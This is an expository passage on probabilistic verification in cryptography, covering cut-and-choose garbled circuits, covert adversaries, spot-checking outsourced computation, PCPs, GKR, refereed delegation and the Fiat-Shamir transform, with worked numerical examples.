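Goldreich and colleagues chose repetition for their best-known protocol. A graph is three-colourable if each point can have one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The prover knows such a colouring and wants to convince the verifier that it exists without giving it away. The paper first explains the protocol with locked boxes:

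1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random (red might become blue, and blue green), puts each point's new colour in a separate locked box, and hands over the boxes.
2. The verifier picks a line at random and announces it.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that line.
4. The verifier rejects if the keys don't fit or if the boxes don't contain two different colours from the agreed three.

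They then start again with a fresh shuffle and new boxes.

A graph of four points with a line between every two has six lines, and it can't be properly coloured with three colours because two points must share one. Whatever the prover puts in the boxes, at least one of the six lines will expose the false claim, and the verifier picks such a line with probability at least 1/6. A false claim therefore survives $k$ rounds with probability at most $(5/6)^k$, which is below one in a million after 76 rounds.

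For a graph with $m$ lines, the number of rounds needed for an error of at most $\delta$ is

$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-1/m)}\;\approx\; m\ln(1/\delta).$$

With 100 lines, reducing the error to one in a million takes 1,375 rounds, and reducing it to $2^{-40}$ (about one in a trillion) takes 2,759. The paper uses $m^2$ rounds, or 10,000 here, which makes the error less than $e^{-100}$.

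The verifier could save rounds by opening more boxes each time, but it would learn too much. Three open boxes might show that two points not joined by a line have the same colour, which is a fact about the prover's colouring. Two boxes at the ends of one line show only two different colours in random order, which the verifier could have generated itself. Reshuffling the colours each round stops the verifier from combining what it sees in different rounds.

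In the digital version, encrypted colours replace the boxes. Each encrypted colour has only one possible decryption, so it is a binding commitment. A prover that knows a colouring needs no unusual computing power. Three-colourability is NP-complete, so any claim with a short written proof can be translated into a claim about colouring a graph and checked with the same protocol.

### Circuits that the verifier cannot read

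In the colouring proof, the parties throw away all the boxes after each round. But with garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s, the parties need the unopened copies. Garbled circuits let two parties compute a result from private inputs without showing them to each other. For example, a buyer and a seller could find out whether the buyer's highest price exceeds the seller's lowest, and learn nothing else about the two prices.

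The parties write the computation as a circuit of simple gates joined by wires, each carrying a 0 or a 1. One party, the prover here, garbles the circuit. It picks two random keys for every wire, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Suppose an AND gate has input wires $a$ and $b$ and output wire $c$. Writing $E_k(z)$ for the encryption of $z$ under the key $k$, the prover computes

$$E_{a_0}(E_{b_0}(c_0)),\quad E_{a_0}(E_{b_1}(c_0)),\quad E_{a_1}(E_{b_0}(c_0)),\quad E_{a_1}(E_{b_1}(c_1)),$$

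and shuffles the four results. The verifier holds one key for $a$ and one for $b$, so it can decrypt only one of the four. This gives it a key for $c$, which it uses in the next gate without knowing whether the key stands for 0 or 1. At the end, a table translates the keys on the output wires into ordinary bits.

The prover sends the keys for its own input bits, and these keys look random to the verifier. For the verifier's input bits, the two use oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the prover offers both keys for each bit and the verifier receives only the one it chooses, without the prover learning which.

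This works well if the prover follows the rules. But a garbled circuit looks like random data, so the prover could garble a different function, perhaps one that always reports a deal, and the verifier would not notice. The prover can open a circuit by revealing both keys for every input wire and the bit that each key stands for. The verifier can then decrypt and check every gate. The verifier must not evaluate an opened circuit on real inputs, because it could read the prover's private bits from the prover's keys. So the prover sends several garbled copies of the same circuit, and the verifier asks the prover to open some and evaluates the rest.

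In the version of cut-and-choose in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010), the prover sends $n$ circuits, the verifier openly names one to keep, and the prover opens all the others. A single bad circuit goes undetected only if the verifier happens to keep it, which has probability $1/n$. If two or more circuits are bad, the prover is always caught because at least one of them is opened.

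Sending the circuits before the choice is not enough, because the prover also supplies keys afterwards. Aumann and Lindell point out that a prover could, at least in theory, build a circuit that computes the right function with one set of keys and a wrong function with another. The prover would then supply the first set if the verifier opened the circuit and the second set if the verifier evaluated it. Their protocol therefore requires the prover to commit to the keys for its own inputs and send these commitments with the circuits.

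Another attack uses the oblivious transfer. The prover offers an invalid key for 0 on the verifier's first input bit. If the bit is 1, the verifier never receives the invalid key. If it is 0, the verifier notices and complains, and the complaint tells the prover what the bit was. To prevent this, the verifier splits each input bit into $t$ random bits that add up to it modulo 2, and the circuit adds them together again. An invalid key now reveals nothing about the real bit unless the prover tampers with all $t$ parts, and the verifier then catches it with probability at least $1-2^{-(t-1)}$. With both defences, the probability of catching a cheating prover is at least

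$$\left(1-\frac1n\right)\left(1-2^{-(t-1)}\right).$$

Three circuits and three parts give 1/2, and ten of each give about 0.9.

### Making one bad circuit useless

If the verifier opens all but one of the $n$ circuits, the error is $1/n$, so the prover must make 100 circuits for an error of 1% and about a trillion for $2^{-40}$. *Secure Two-Party Computation via Cut-and-Choose Oblivious Transfer* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2011) achieves $2^{-40}$ with 128 circuits. The verifier opens half of them, evaluates the other half, and takes the majority output. To change the result, the prover needs at least 33 bad circuits among the 64 evaluated and none among the 64 opened. By the sampling formula, the probability that 33 bad circuits all escape opening is $\binom{95}{64}/\binom{128}{64}$, about $2^{-41}$. In general, the error is at most $2^{-0.311n}$.

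The verifier opens a smaller share of the circuits than before, yet the error is far lower because of the majority vote. To cheat, the prover must now spoil about a quarter of all the circuits, and the verifier can easily detect that many by opening circuits at random.

If two circuits give different outputs, the verifier knows that the prover cheated but still takes a vote, because stopping can reveal private data. For example, a prover could make one circuit that outputs garbage only if the verifier's first input bit is 0. If the verifier then stops, the prover learns the bit. Lindell (2015), in *Fast Cut-and-Choose-Based Protocols for Malicious and Covert Adversaries*, calls it an "absurd situation" that the verifier knows about the cheating and can do nothing.

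His solution is a second, much smaller joint computation. If all the circuits are correct, the verifier can never obtain both the 0 key and the 1 key of the same output wire. If it obtains both, it enters them into the second computation as proof of cheating and receives the prover's private input. It can then compute the correct result itself. The prover cannot tell whether the verifier got its answer this way or from the circuits, so the prover learns nothing about the verifier's input.

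One correct circuit among those evaluated is now enough to protect the verifier. The verifier tosses a coin for each circuit to decide whether to open it. A cheating prover succeeds only if the verifier opens every good circuit and evaluates every bad one. Only one of the $2^n$ possible selections does this, so the error is $2^{-n}$, and 40 circuits are enough for $2^{-40}$. If the verifier always opened exactly half, the error would be $1/\binom{n}{n/2}$, the same expression as in Rabin's signatures, and reaching $2^{-40}$ would take 44 circuits.

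The second computation still needs about $3n$ circuits and a majority vote, but each of those circuits has only one AND gate per bit of the prover's input, however large the main function is. In Lindell's comparison for AES, a standard cipher whose circuit has about 6,800 gates, his method cuts the number of encryptions from about 11 million to under 4 million, although it needs more of the slower public-key operations. For very small circuits, the method adds more work than it removes.

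The verifier in this protocol makes its choice before it receives the circuits, because the choice determines which keys it gets in the oblivious transfer. It reveals the choice only after the circuits have arrived, so the prover cannot tailor the circuits to it.

### When a modest chance of detection is enough

Some situations don't require a chance of error as low as one in a trillion. Aumann and Lindell argue that many companies, institutions and individuals would cheat if they could get away with it, but can't risk the embarrassment of being caught. They call such a party a covert adversary. Earlier definitions mostly assumed that dishonest parties would either follow the protocol while trying to learn private information, or deviate from it in any way they liked.

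Aumann and Lindell's definition has a parameter $\varepsilon$, the deterrence factor. If a party's strategy lets it cheat successfully with probability $p$, the others must catch it with probability at least $\varepsilon p$. The required probability depends on $p$ because a party that cheats in only one run out of a hundred can't be caught in half of all runs. For $\varepsilon=0.99$, their protocol needs 100 circuits, Lindell and Pinkas's needs 24 and Lindell's needs 8.

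Whether a given $\varepsilon$ deters anyone depends on what is at stake. Suppose that cheating brings a gain $G$ and that getting caught costs a penalty $L$. A prover that keeps its gain even when caught loses on average if

$$\varepsilon L > G.$$

If the cheater also forfeits the gain when caught, the condition becomes $\varepsilon L>(1-\varepsilon)G$, which is easier to meet. The strongest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions requires that a cheater who is caught learns nothing. They compare the weaker alternative to letting a caught bank robber keep the money.

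If cheating is worth \$1 million and $\varepsilon$ is 1/2, a penalty above \$2 million is enough, or above \$1 million if the cheater also forfeits the gain. With the sample of 100 items out of 1,000, a prover that gains \$1 million from one bad item has only a 10% chance of being caught, so the penalty has to exceed \$10 million. If the prover needs ten bad items for the same gain, the chance of being caught is about 65% and a penalty of \$1.6 million is enough.

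A modest detection rate can therefore be enough if the penalty is large compared with the gain and the prover believes it will be enforced. Cheating is also more likely to be caught if the prover has to do it repeatedly. At a 10% detection rate per attempt, a prover that cheats twenty times has a 12% chance of never being caught. A modest rate is not enough if one success is worth more than any penalty the verifier could impose, or if the prover doesn't expect to be around to face it. Aumann and Lindell say their guarantee does not rule out successful cheating, and a prover willing to take the risk may well obtain the other party's private data.

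Deterrence also requires reliable accusations. Aumann and Lindell insist that the protocol almost never accuse an honest party, because otherwise a real cheater could blame a fault in the protocol. All honest parties must also agree on who cheated, or they could not punish anyone. A public choice helps because, if the prover has signed its commitments, outsiders can compare an opened item with its commitment and see for themselves that it is bad.

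### Refusing to open

A prover that dislikes the verifier's choice may refuse to answer. Suppose it has spoiled one circuit out of ten, and the verifier lets it restart the protocol after a computer crash. If the verifier happens to keep the bad circuit unopened, the prover opens the other nine. Otherwise it reports a crash and asks to start again. It needs ten attempts on average to succeed, and it never has to open a bad circuit.

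The verifier therefore has to treat a refusal as a failed check. In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, a verifier that does not receive the openings declares the prover corrupt, just as if it had found a bad circuit. If the prover opens everything correctly but then does not send the keys for its own input, the verifier records only that the prover aborted.

Aumann and Lindell concede that this rule could punish an honest party whose computer crashes. They answer that each party can save its input, random choices and all incoming messages to disk before it replies, so that after a crash it can restart and send the same reply. They would find it highly suspicious if a machine crashed at the critical moment and its disk was also destroyed. For those who find this too harsh, they offer a variant in which an honest crash never counts as cheating, but it needs a stronger form of oblivious transfer.

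Silence is also harder to prove to outsiders than a bad opening, since a dishonest verifier could claim it never received an answer. The parties can settle this by publicly posting both the choice and the openings, with a deadline they agree on beforehand.

In the protocols above, an honest prover has no reason to refuse to open an item, because opened circuits contain only random keys and opened boxes contain only shuffled colours. But when the sealed items are real records, such as a hospital's patient files, the prover may have a legitimate reason to keep one closed. If the verifier accepts that reason, a dishonest prover can use it too. The two sides could instead agree, before the prover commits, on a trusted inspector who may see any item the verifier picks.

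## How can a few openings check a long outsourced computation?

The sealed items can also be the parts of one large job. The prover commits to the result of each part, and the verifier redoes a few chosen at random. A few are enough if the parts are independent, because a prover that wants to save much effort has to skip many of them, and random checks easily detect that. But if each part builds on the one before, a single wrong part can make the final result wrong, and a few random checks may miss it.

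Most volunteer computing jobs consist of independent parts. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, split its data into small units and sent them to volunteers' home computers. In *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations*, Setty, Blumberg and Walfish counted about 30 volunteer projects using the BOINC platform in 2011, and noted that some volunteers returned wrong answers. A few SETI@home users tried to inflate their donated computing time to climb the public list of top contributors. Provers that are paid for their work have a stronger reason to cheat than these volunteers did.

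Many projects send each unit to several volunteers and compare the answers. Zhao and Lo point out that volunteers can agree to return the same wrong answer, and that the extra copies use a lot of computing power even when everyone is honest.

### Planting known answers or sampling committed ones

In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (2001), Philippe Golle and Ilya Mironov proposed a check that uses answers the verifier already knows. Suppose the prover has to try a million inputs $x$ and report any for which $f(x)$ equals a given target, as in a search for a lost key. The verifier secretly picks ten of the inputs, computes $f$ for each, and adds the results, called ringers, to the list of targets. The prover cannot distinguish the ringers from the real target and has to report the inputs that produce them. If it tries only 80% of the inputs, it finds all ten with probability $0.8^{10}$,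 or about 11%. With twenty ringers, the probability falls to about 1%.

The function must be hard to invert, or the prover could work backwards from the ringers to the inputs. The verifier must also hide the number of ringers, or the prover could stop after finding the last one. The verifier can hide the number by adding fake targets that no input produces. Zhao and Lo's scheme, Quiz, similarly hides whole test tasks among real ones that look just like them.

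In *Uncheatable grid computing*, Du, Jia and colleagues (2004) replaced the planted secrets with a commitment. The prover computes $f$ for every input, builds a Merkle tree over all the results, and sends the root. The verifier picks inputs at random and announces them only after receiving the root. The prover opens the results for those inputs, and the verifier recomputes them and checks each opening against the root. If the prover did a fraction $r$ of the work and made up the rest of the results, it passes all $m$ sampled checks with probability about $r^m$.

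In *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, Murugesan and Du applied this to programs that score the ways a drug molecule could fit into a protein. One job produced ten billion scores, and the verifier sampled 1,000 of them, so it redid one ten-millionth of the work. The messages totaled 0.53 megabytes, whereas sending every score would have taken 20 gigabytes. A prover that skipped 1% of the scores would go undetected with probability $0.99^{1000}$, about 1 in 23,000.

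The formula assumes that the prover can't guess a result without computing it. In a search where almost every result is "no match", a lazy prover could commit to "no match" everywhere and pass nearly every sample. The prover therefore has to commit to something it can obtain only by doing the work, such as the numerical score of each fit.

Unlike ringers, sampling needs no preparation and works even if $f$ is easy to invert. The verifier keeps no secrets, and anyone who has the root and the openings can repeat the check.

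### What acceptance and rejection reveal

A verifier that reuses a hidden check can also leak it through its decisions to accept or reject answers. The reusable key for matrix products described earlier is a secret vector $r$, which the verifier multiplies with every answer. If $r$ consists of zeros and ones, a prover can return an answer that is wrong only in its first entry. The answer passes if the first entry of $r$ is 0 and fails if it is 1, so the decision reveals that entry. By repeating this for each entry, the prover learns all of $r$.

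The leak is much slower if the verifier draws the entries of $r$ from a very large range, because each rejection then rules out only a tiny share of the possibilities. The verifier could also stop dealing with the prover after the first rejection. But an honest prover's machines can also make errors, so a customer might not want to drop a supplier over one failed check.

Chung, Kalai and Vadhan (2010), in *Improved Delegation of Computation using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, ran into the same problem with more elaborate hidden tests. In their simplest scheme, the verifier picks a random test input in advance and computes the function for it. Later it sends this input and the real one in random order, and accepts only if the answer to the test input is correct. If the prover can't tell the two inputs apart, it gets a wrong answer accepted with probability at most one half. To make them look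 alike, the verifier encrypts both with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets the prover compute on encrypted data. Using many encrypted copies of each input makes the probability of accepting a wrong answer negligible.

Each prepared test works only once, because a prover that has identified the test inputs can answer those correctly and cheat on the rest. Another layer of encryption lets the verifier reuse its tests, but only until the prover learns that the verifier has rejected an answer. After a rejection, the verifier must either keep its decision secret or repeat the preparation, which can take as much work as the computation itself. The verifier will find it difficult to keep the rejection secret if it wants to complain or withhold payment.

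*Delegation of Computation without Rejection Problem from Designated Verifier CS-Proofs* (Goldwasser, Lin and Rubinstein, 2011) presents a scheme that stays sound even if the prover learns whether the verifier accepted each proof. The scheme still uses a secret key, and its security rests partly on a new cryptographic assumption.

A fresh public challenge avoids the problem. The prover knows what it committed to and which items the verifier has drawn, so it can work out the verifier's decision itself and learns nothing from hearing it. Each challenge is independent of the earlier ones, so the prover can't use past decisions to prepare for it.

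### When one wrong step is enough

Suppose a program adds up a million payments, and the prover commits to the running total after each one. At payment 400,000, the prover adds an extra \$1 million, but it does every other step correctly. The final total is therefore wrong because of a single step. A verifier that checks 1,000 random steps has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Computer scientists have found three ways around this. The prover can encode the computation so that one wrong step affects nearly every part of the proof. The verifier can use random points to reduce a claim about the whole computation to a claim about its input. Or a second prover can help locate the wrong step.

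### Encoding the computation

Any program with a fixed running time can be written as a circuit of simple gates, as Walfish and Blumberg explain in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*. A transcript of the computation lists the value on every wire, and it is valid if every gate's output follows from its inputs. For example, if a circuit has two AND gates, $c=ab$ and $y=cd$, and the inputs $a$, $b$ and $d$ are all 1, then $y$ should be 1. A prover can falsely claim $y=0$ by writing $c=0$ in the transcript. The only error is then at the first gate, since $y=0$ follows from $c=0$ and $d=1$.

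The errors at the two gates are $e_1=c-ab$ and $e_2=y-cd$. The verifier can combine them into a single polynomial:

$$Q(t)=e_1t+e_2t^2.$$

If both gates are correct, $Q(t)$ is zero for every $t$. In the false transcript, $e_1=-1$ and $e_2=0$, so $Q(t)=-t$. Modulo 101, this is nonzero for 100 of the 101 possible values of $t$. For a circuit with $n$ gates, if any gate is wrong, $Q(t)$ is zero for at most $n$ values of $t$. With a million gates and a field of about $2^{61}$ elements, the chance that a random $t$ misses the error is less than one in a trillion.

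The verifier now needs the value of $Q$ at its random point. If it simply asked, the prover would answer 0. But with the brackets expanded,

$$Q(t)=t\,c+t^2y-t\,ab-t^2cd,$$

which is a weighted sum of wire values plus a weighted sum of products of two wire values. The prover therefore writes out two tables. One contains the weighted sum of the wire values for every possible choice of weights, and the other does the same for the products. The verifier works out the weights from $t$ and looks up one entry in each table.

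When the arithmetic is modulo 101, changing one wire value changes about 99% of the first table, because it affects every entry that gives the wire a nonzero weight. A prover could also fill the tables with numbers that match no transcript, so the verifier spot-checks their structure. For example, the entries for two choices of weights must add up to the entry for the sum of those weights. If the tables have only a few bad entries, the verifier is unlikely to read any of them.

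Such a pair of tables is a simple probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, a proof that a verifier can check by reading a few random places. It is far too long to be practical. For the five wires in the example, the first table alone has $101^5$ entries, about 10.5 billion. Later constructions are much shorter, and their length grows only as a fixed power of the running time. According to the PCP theorem and later refinements, a verifier can perform one check by reading three randomly chosen bits of a suitably encoded proof. A false proof passes about half the time, so the verifier repeats the check with new random choices.

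The verifier still needs access to a long proof that the prover can't alter after seeing which places it wants to read. In 1992 Joe Kilian achieved this with a Merkle tree:

1. The verifier picks a hash function and sends it to the prover.
2. The prover writes the PCP, hashes it into a Merkle tree and sends the root.
3. The verifier tosses its coins openly, and these determine which positions it will read.
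4. The prover opens those positions, and the verifier checks the openings and runs the PCP's tests.

For a proof with $2^{30}$ positions and a 256-bit hash, each opening is about 1 kilobyte, so a hundred openings take about 100 kilobytes. The procedure is the same as in Du and colleagues' sampling, except that the tree contains an encoding in which a single mistake shows up almost everywhere.

The verifier doesn't have to trust anyone, but the check is reliable only if the prover can't find hash collisions. The verifier's work grows with the length of the input and only slowly with the computation's running time. The prover has to run the computation, encode it and hash the encoding. *Untangling the Security of Kilian's Protocol* (Chiesa, Dall'Agnol and colleagues, 2025) proves the tightest known bounds on the protocol's security, although a precise account is still missing.

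Some systems hide the positions instead. Pinocchio, for example, encrypts its questions in advance, so the prover answers them without knowing which positions they concern. The same questions can be reused for any number of runs, and anyone can check the answers. But everyone has to trust whoever created the questions, because a prover that knew them could cheat.

In 2013 both approaches required a lot of computation. Walfish and Blumberg compared several systems on the multiplication of two 128-by-128 matrices. Zaatar, which makes the prover commit before it receives the questions, needed 26 milliseconds to verify a product that took 103 milliseconds to compute exactly. But it needed minutes of preparation, so the verifier saved time only after checking thousands of products. The provers were typically several orders of magnitude slower than the plain computation.

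### Checking a circuit layer by layer

In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published a protocol, now usually called GKR, that needs no PCP. It applies sumcheck to a circuit arranged in layers, where each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below.

The protocol turns the values in each layer into a polynomial. Suppose a layer has four values, 3, 5, 2 and 7. The polynomial

$$V(a,b)=3-a+2b+3ab$$

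takes these values at $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. At the point $(4,6)$ it equals 83. If the last value were 8 instead of 7, the polynomial would gain an extra $ab$, and its value at $(4,6)$ would be 107, or 6 modulo 101. The two polynomials agree only where $a$ or $b$ is zero, so they differ at 10,000 of the 10,201 possible points.

The prover sends the claimed outputs. The verifier turns them into a polynomial and evaluates it at a random point. That value equals a long sum over the gates and the values in the layer below, so the two parties run sumcheck on it. Sumcheck ends with claims about the lower layer's polynomial at two random points, and the parties use another random draw to merge these into one claim (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026, *zkComposer*). They repeat this for each layer until they reach the input, where the verifier can check the remaining claim itself.

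As in sumcheck, a prover that claims a false output almost always has to keep defending false values. The prover never sends the circuit's intermediate values and doesn't have to commit to them, because it fixes each answer before it sees the next random point. The protocol is therefore sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier hides nothing, and no other party has to be honest.

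For a circuit with 100 layers of about a million gates each, sumcheck takes about 40 rounds per layer, or 4,000 in all. The verifier reads 4,000 short polynomials instead of recomputing 100 million gates. It also has to evaluate a formula for the circuit's wiring, which is quick only if the wiring follows a regular pattern. By 2013, Thaler had reduced the prover's work for some highly regular circuits to between 10 and 100 times the work of the plain computation.

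The verifier's work also grows with the number of layers. The program that adds up payments would have about a million layers if written step by step, so checking it this way would take at least as much work as running it. Computations that use very little memory can be rearranged into circuits with few layers, but not every program can be. Kilian's protocol does not require a circuit with few layers.

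### Two provers who disagree

A verifier that can ask two provers to run the same program needs no elaborate encoding. *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues, 2008) studies schemes in which an employer gives the same job to several contractors and double-checks it only when their answers differ. In refereed delegation, the double check takes little computation because the verifier finds the first step on which the provers disagree.

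In the million-payment example, each prover builds a Merkle tree over its running totals and sends the root. A tree with 20 levels below the root has room for 1,048,576 totals, which is enough. If the two roots match, the verifier accepts the result. If they differ, it asks both provers for the two hashes directly below the root and compares the hashes for the left half. If those differ, the search continues on the left, and otherwise it continues on the right.

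In this case the totals first differ after payment 400,000. The provers' hashes for the left half, totals 0 to 524,287, differ, so the verifier goes left. Their hashes for totals 0 to 262,143 match, so the verifier then goes right. Each round halves the range, and after 20 rounds only the total after payment 400,000 is left. Both provers agree on the total just before it, so the verifier adds payment 400,000 to that total and sees which prover is wrong.

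The dispute takes 20 rounds, a few kilobytes of hashes and one addition. A billion steps would take 30 rounds. If the program uses a lot of memory, the provers also hash the memory into a Merkle tree at each step, so they need to open only the few places that the disputed step reads or changes.

The verifier uses no randomness in this search. Predicting every question would not help the provers, because the roots have already fixed their answers, and each pair of hashes must match the hash above it. At least one prover must be honest, although the verifier doesn't need to know which. If both return the same wrong result, the dispute never begins. Each honest prover must run the program once and compute the hashes, so using two provers takes at least twice as much computation as running the program once. The verifier keeps no secrets, but both provers must be able to see all the data.

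Canetti, Riva and Rothblum made refereed delegation practical for cloud computing in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011). *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes Quin, their prototype for ordinary Windows programs, which they tested on live cloud servers. Quin's only cryptographic assumption is a collision-resistant hash function.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, use the same search to settle disputes about AI training. An auditor repeats the training run and compares its Merkle root with the trainer's. If the roots differ, they search for the first stretch on which they disagree, and a judge with little computing power can redo just that stretch. A trainer that does not supply a requested hash in time fails the audit. The two machines must produce exactly the same numbers,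 or rounding differences alone would start a dispute.

*Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea to judging how good a machine-learning model is. A learner that can question two competing provers, one of them honest, can judge black-box models more accurately and with far fewer resources than it could alone.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

These methods suit blockchains, where thousands of computers would otherwise have to repeat every transaction. Networks called rollups bundle transactions and process them away from the main chain. According to Spark's *Verifiable Computation*, an industry glossary, a rollup can compress thousands of transactions into one proof that all the other computers can check with little computation. Other rollups, such as Arbitrum, post results without a proof and let anyone dispute them. A search much like the one above then narrows the dispute to a single step.

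Some systems still use plain sampling where the parts of a computation are independent. The Innovation Game, a network that rewards participants for solving computational problems, makes them open randomly chosen solutions from a Merkle tree and penalises those who fail. In an example from TIG Foundation's *Probabilistic Verification*, a participant fakes half of its solutions, and three samples expose it with probability 87.5%.

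Several recent systems use GKR to prove that an answer came from a particular AI model without revealing the model's weights. The prover commits to the weights, so soundness again depends on a limit on the prover's computing power. Sanjaya and colleagues measured one such system, zkGPT, on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, the model took 94.55 milliseconds to produce a response, and the proof for 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) took 147.7 seconds, about 1,560 times as long. Their own system splits the model into sections and proves them in parallel. The prover commits to the values passed between sections, so it cannot use different values on the two sides. Working in parallel makes the proof up to 6.84 times faster, but even with that speedup it would take more than 200 times as long as the response.

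Proofs of training take even more computation, since training repeats a similar calculation many times and also updates the weights. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes for a single batch of 16 inputs to VGG-11, a small image classifier.

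## When can a hash function stand in for the verifier's coins?

Most of the public-coin protocols described so far need a verifier who is present to toss coins at the right moment. The Fiat-Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986, removes this need. The prover hashes its claim together with everything it has sent so far, and uses the result as the next challenge. It can't tell what the hash will be until it has settled on the data being hashed, so it still has to commit before it learns the challenge.

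### Schnorr's protocol in small numbers

Claus Schnorr's identification protocol lets a prover show that it knows a secret number without revealing it. The first eleven powers of 2, modulo 23, are

$$2,\;4,\;8,\;16,\;9,\;18,\;13,\;3,\;6,\;12,\;1,$$

and after that they repeat, so exponents count modulo 11. The prover picks a secret exponent $x=7$ and publishes $\gamma=2^7=13$. Anyone can read $x$ off this short list, but with a modulus hundreds of digits long, nobody has a practical way for an ordinary computer to get from $\gamma$ back to $x$. *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir*, a post on the Vac research forum, gives the protocol in general form. With these numbers it runs as follows:

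1. The prover picks a random exponent $t=4$ and sends $\alpha=2^4=16$.
2. The verifier draws a challenge $c$ from 0 to 10, say 5, and shows it.
3. The prover sends $z=t+xc=4+35=39$, or 6 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that $2^z=\alpha\gamma^c$. The left side is $2^6=18$. The right side is $16\cdot 13^5=16\cdot 4=64$, which is also 18 modulo 23.

A prover that doesn't know $x$ can prepare for one challenge. If it guesses that $c$ will be 5, it picks an answer first, say $z=3$, and works backwards to $\alpha=2^3/13^5=8/4=2$. It passes if the verifier draws 5. It can't prepare for a second challenge with the same $\alpha$, because it could then compute the secret from the two answers as $x=(z-z')/(c-c')$. (With $\alpha=16$, the answers to 5 and 8 are 6 and 5, so $x=1/(-3)$, which is 7 modulo 11.) A prover without the secret therefore passes with probability 1/11.

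In the Fiat-Shamir version, the prover computes $c$ itself by hashing 2, 13 and 16 and reducing the result modulo 11. Suppose this gives $c=9$. Then $z=4+63=67$, which is 1 modulo 11, and the proof is the pair $(16,1)$. A reader repeats the hash, gets 9, and checks that $2^1=2$ equals $16\cdot 13^9=16\cdot 3=48$ modulo 23. If the prover also includes a message in the hash input, the proof becomes a digital signature on that message, which was one of the transform's original uses.

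### Why the coins have to be public

Anyone, including the prover, can compute the hash. In a public-coin protocol this reveals nothing extra, since the prover would see the coins anyway. In the private-coin proof about two graphs, the correct answer is the coin toss itself, so the prover could compute it from the hash. A hash can therefore replace the coins only in the public-coin version of that proof.

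### A proof that anyone can check later

A recording of the interactive protocol is not convincing evidence for anyone who was not there, because the prover and verifier could have agreed on $c=5$ beforehand. They could then have written down $\alpha=2$, $c=5$, $z=3$, which passes the check even though neither of them knows $x$. If $c$ is instead computed from $\alpha$ with a hash function, a later reader can tell that $\alpha$ came before $c$. The prover writes one proof, and anyone can check it at any time.

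Blockchains depend on using a hash function in place of the verifier's coins, because no single verifier is available to issue challenges. Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov add in *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* that live challenges on a blockchain would require several expensive rounds of messages and a source of randomness that nobody can bias.

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) makes a similar case for machine learning. An interactive proof about a learned model may require the developer to repeat the original computation for each verifier. If that is too expensive, the developer might run the proof with only one verifier, whom everyone else would have to trust.

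Their alternative is a certificate that the developer publishes with the model. It is designed for algorithms that learn by making a long series of statistical queries to the data, where each query may depend on earlier answers. The certificate lists the answers. A user reruns the algorithm with these answers to recover the queries, then checks all the answers together against a sample of the user's own data. For $k$ queries, the sample needed for learning grows roughly with $\sqrt{k}$, while the sample needed for checking grows with $\log k$. The user therefore needs less data, but still does about as much computing as the original algorithm.

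If the algorithm uses no randomness, the list of answers is enough. For randomized algorithms, Ngo and Kim first convert the protocol to public coins and then apply Fiat-Shamir.

### The price of unlimited attempts

Security proofs for the transform usually treat the hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a fresh random value for every new input and the same value whenever that input repeats. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, credit David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern with showing in 1996 that the transform is sound in this model.

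The guarantee is weaker than the interactive one. A prover facing a live verifier gets one attempt, and the verifier sees it fail. A prover working alone can change a random number in its first message, compute the new challenge, and discard the attempt if it doesn't like the result. Let $\varepsilon$ be the soundness error of an interactive protocol with a single challenge. Each hash then gives the prover a chance of at most $\varepsilon$, so after $Q$ hashes

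$$\Pr[\text{false claim accepted}]\;\lesssim\; Q\,\varepsilon.$$

An error of $2^{-40}$ is very safe against a single attempt. But a machine that tries a billion hashes a second makes $2^{40}$ attempts in about 18 minutes, which gives it a 63% chance of success. Designers therefore often aim for an interactive error of around $2^{-128}$. Even after $2^{80}$ hashes, a prover's chance is then at most about $2^{-48}$, or one in 280 trillion. (An audit that would catch a cheat half the time offers almost no protection in this form, because the prover needs two attempts on average.)

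Protocols with many rounds can lose much more security. In the colouring proof for the graph of four points, 76 rounds reduce the error to below one in a million. But if a hash of the conversation so far picks the line in each round, the prover can forge the proof one round at a time. It seals a colouring with one bad line and computes which line the hash picks. If the hash picks the bad line, the prover seals the colours again with new random values and gets a new pick. Otherwise, it keeps the round and starts the next. Each round takes 1.2 attempts on average, so the forgery takes about 91 attempts. If the prover had to seal all 76 colourings before one hash picked all 76 lines, the prover would need about a million attempts.

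*The Fiat—Shamir Transformation of (Γ_1,…,Γ_μ)-Special-Sound Interactive Proofs* (2026) states that, in general, the soundness error can worsen exponentially with the number of rounds when a hash function replaces the verifier's coins. The exceptions include protocols with a generalised form of the property that Schnorr's protocol has, which is that anyone who could answer enough different challenges would reveal the secret. In Ngo and Kim's certificates, the loss grows exponentially with the number of times the algorithm draws fresh randomness, so their result covers only algorithms that do this a fixed number of times.

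Arnon and Yogev note that for protocols with many rounds, the transform needs a stronger condition called round-by-round soundness. Every partial conversation about a false claim is either doomed or not. The conversation starts doomed, and the verifier rejects if it ends doomed. Whatever the prover sends, the next challenge must have only a tiny probability of rescuing a doomed conversation. A prover that redraws challenges can then raise its chance of success to about $Q$ times this per-round probability, however many rounds there are.

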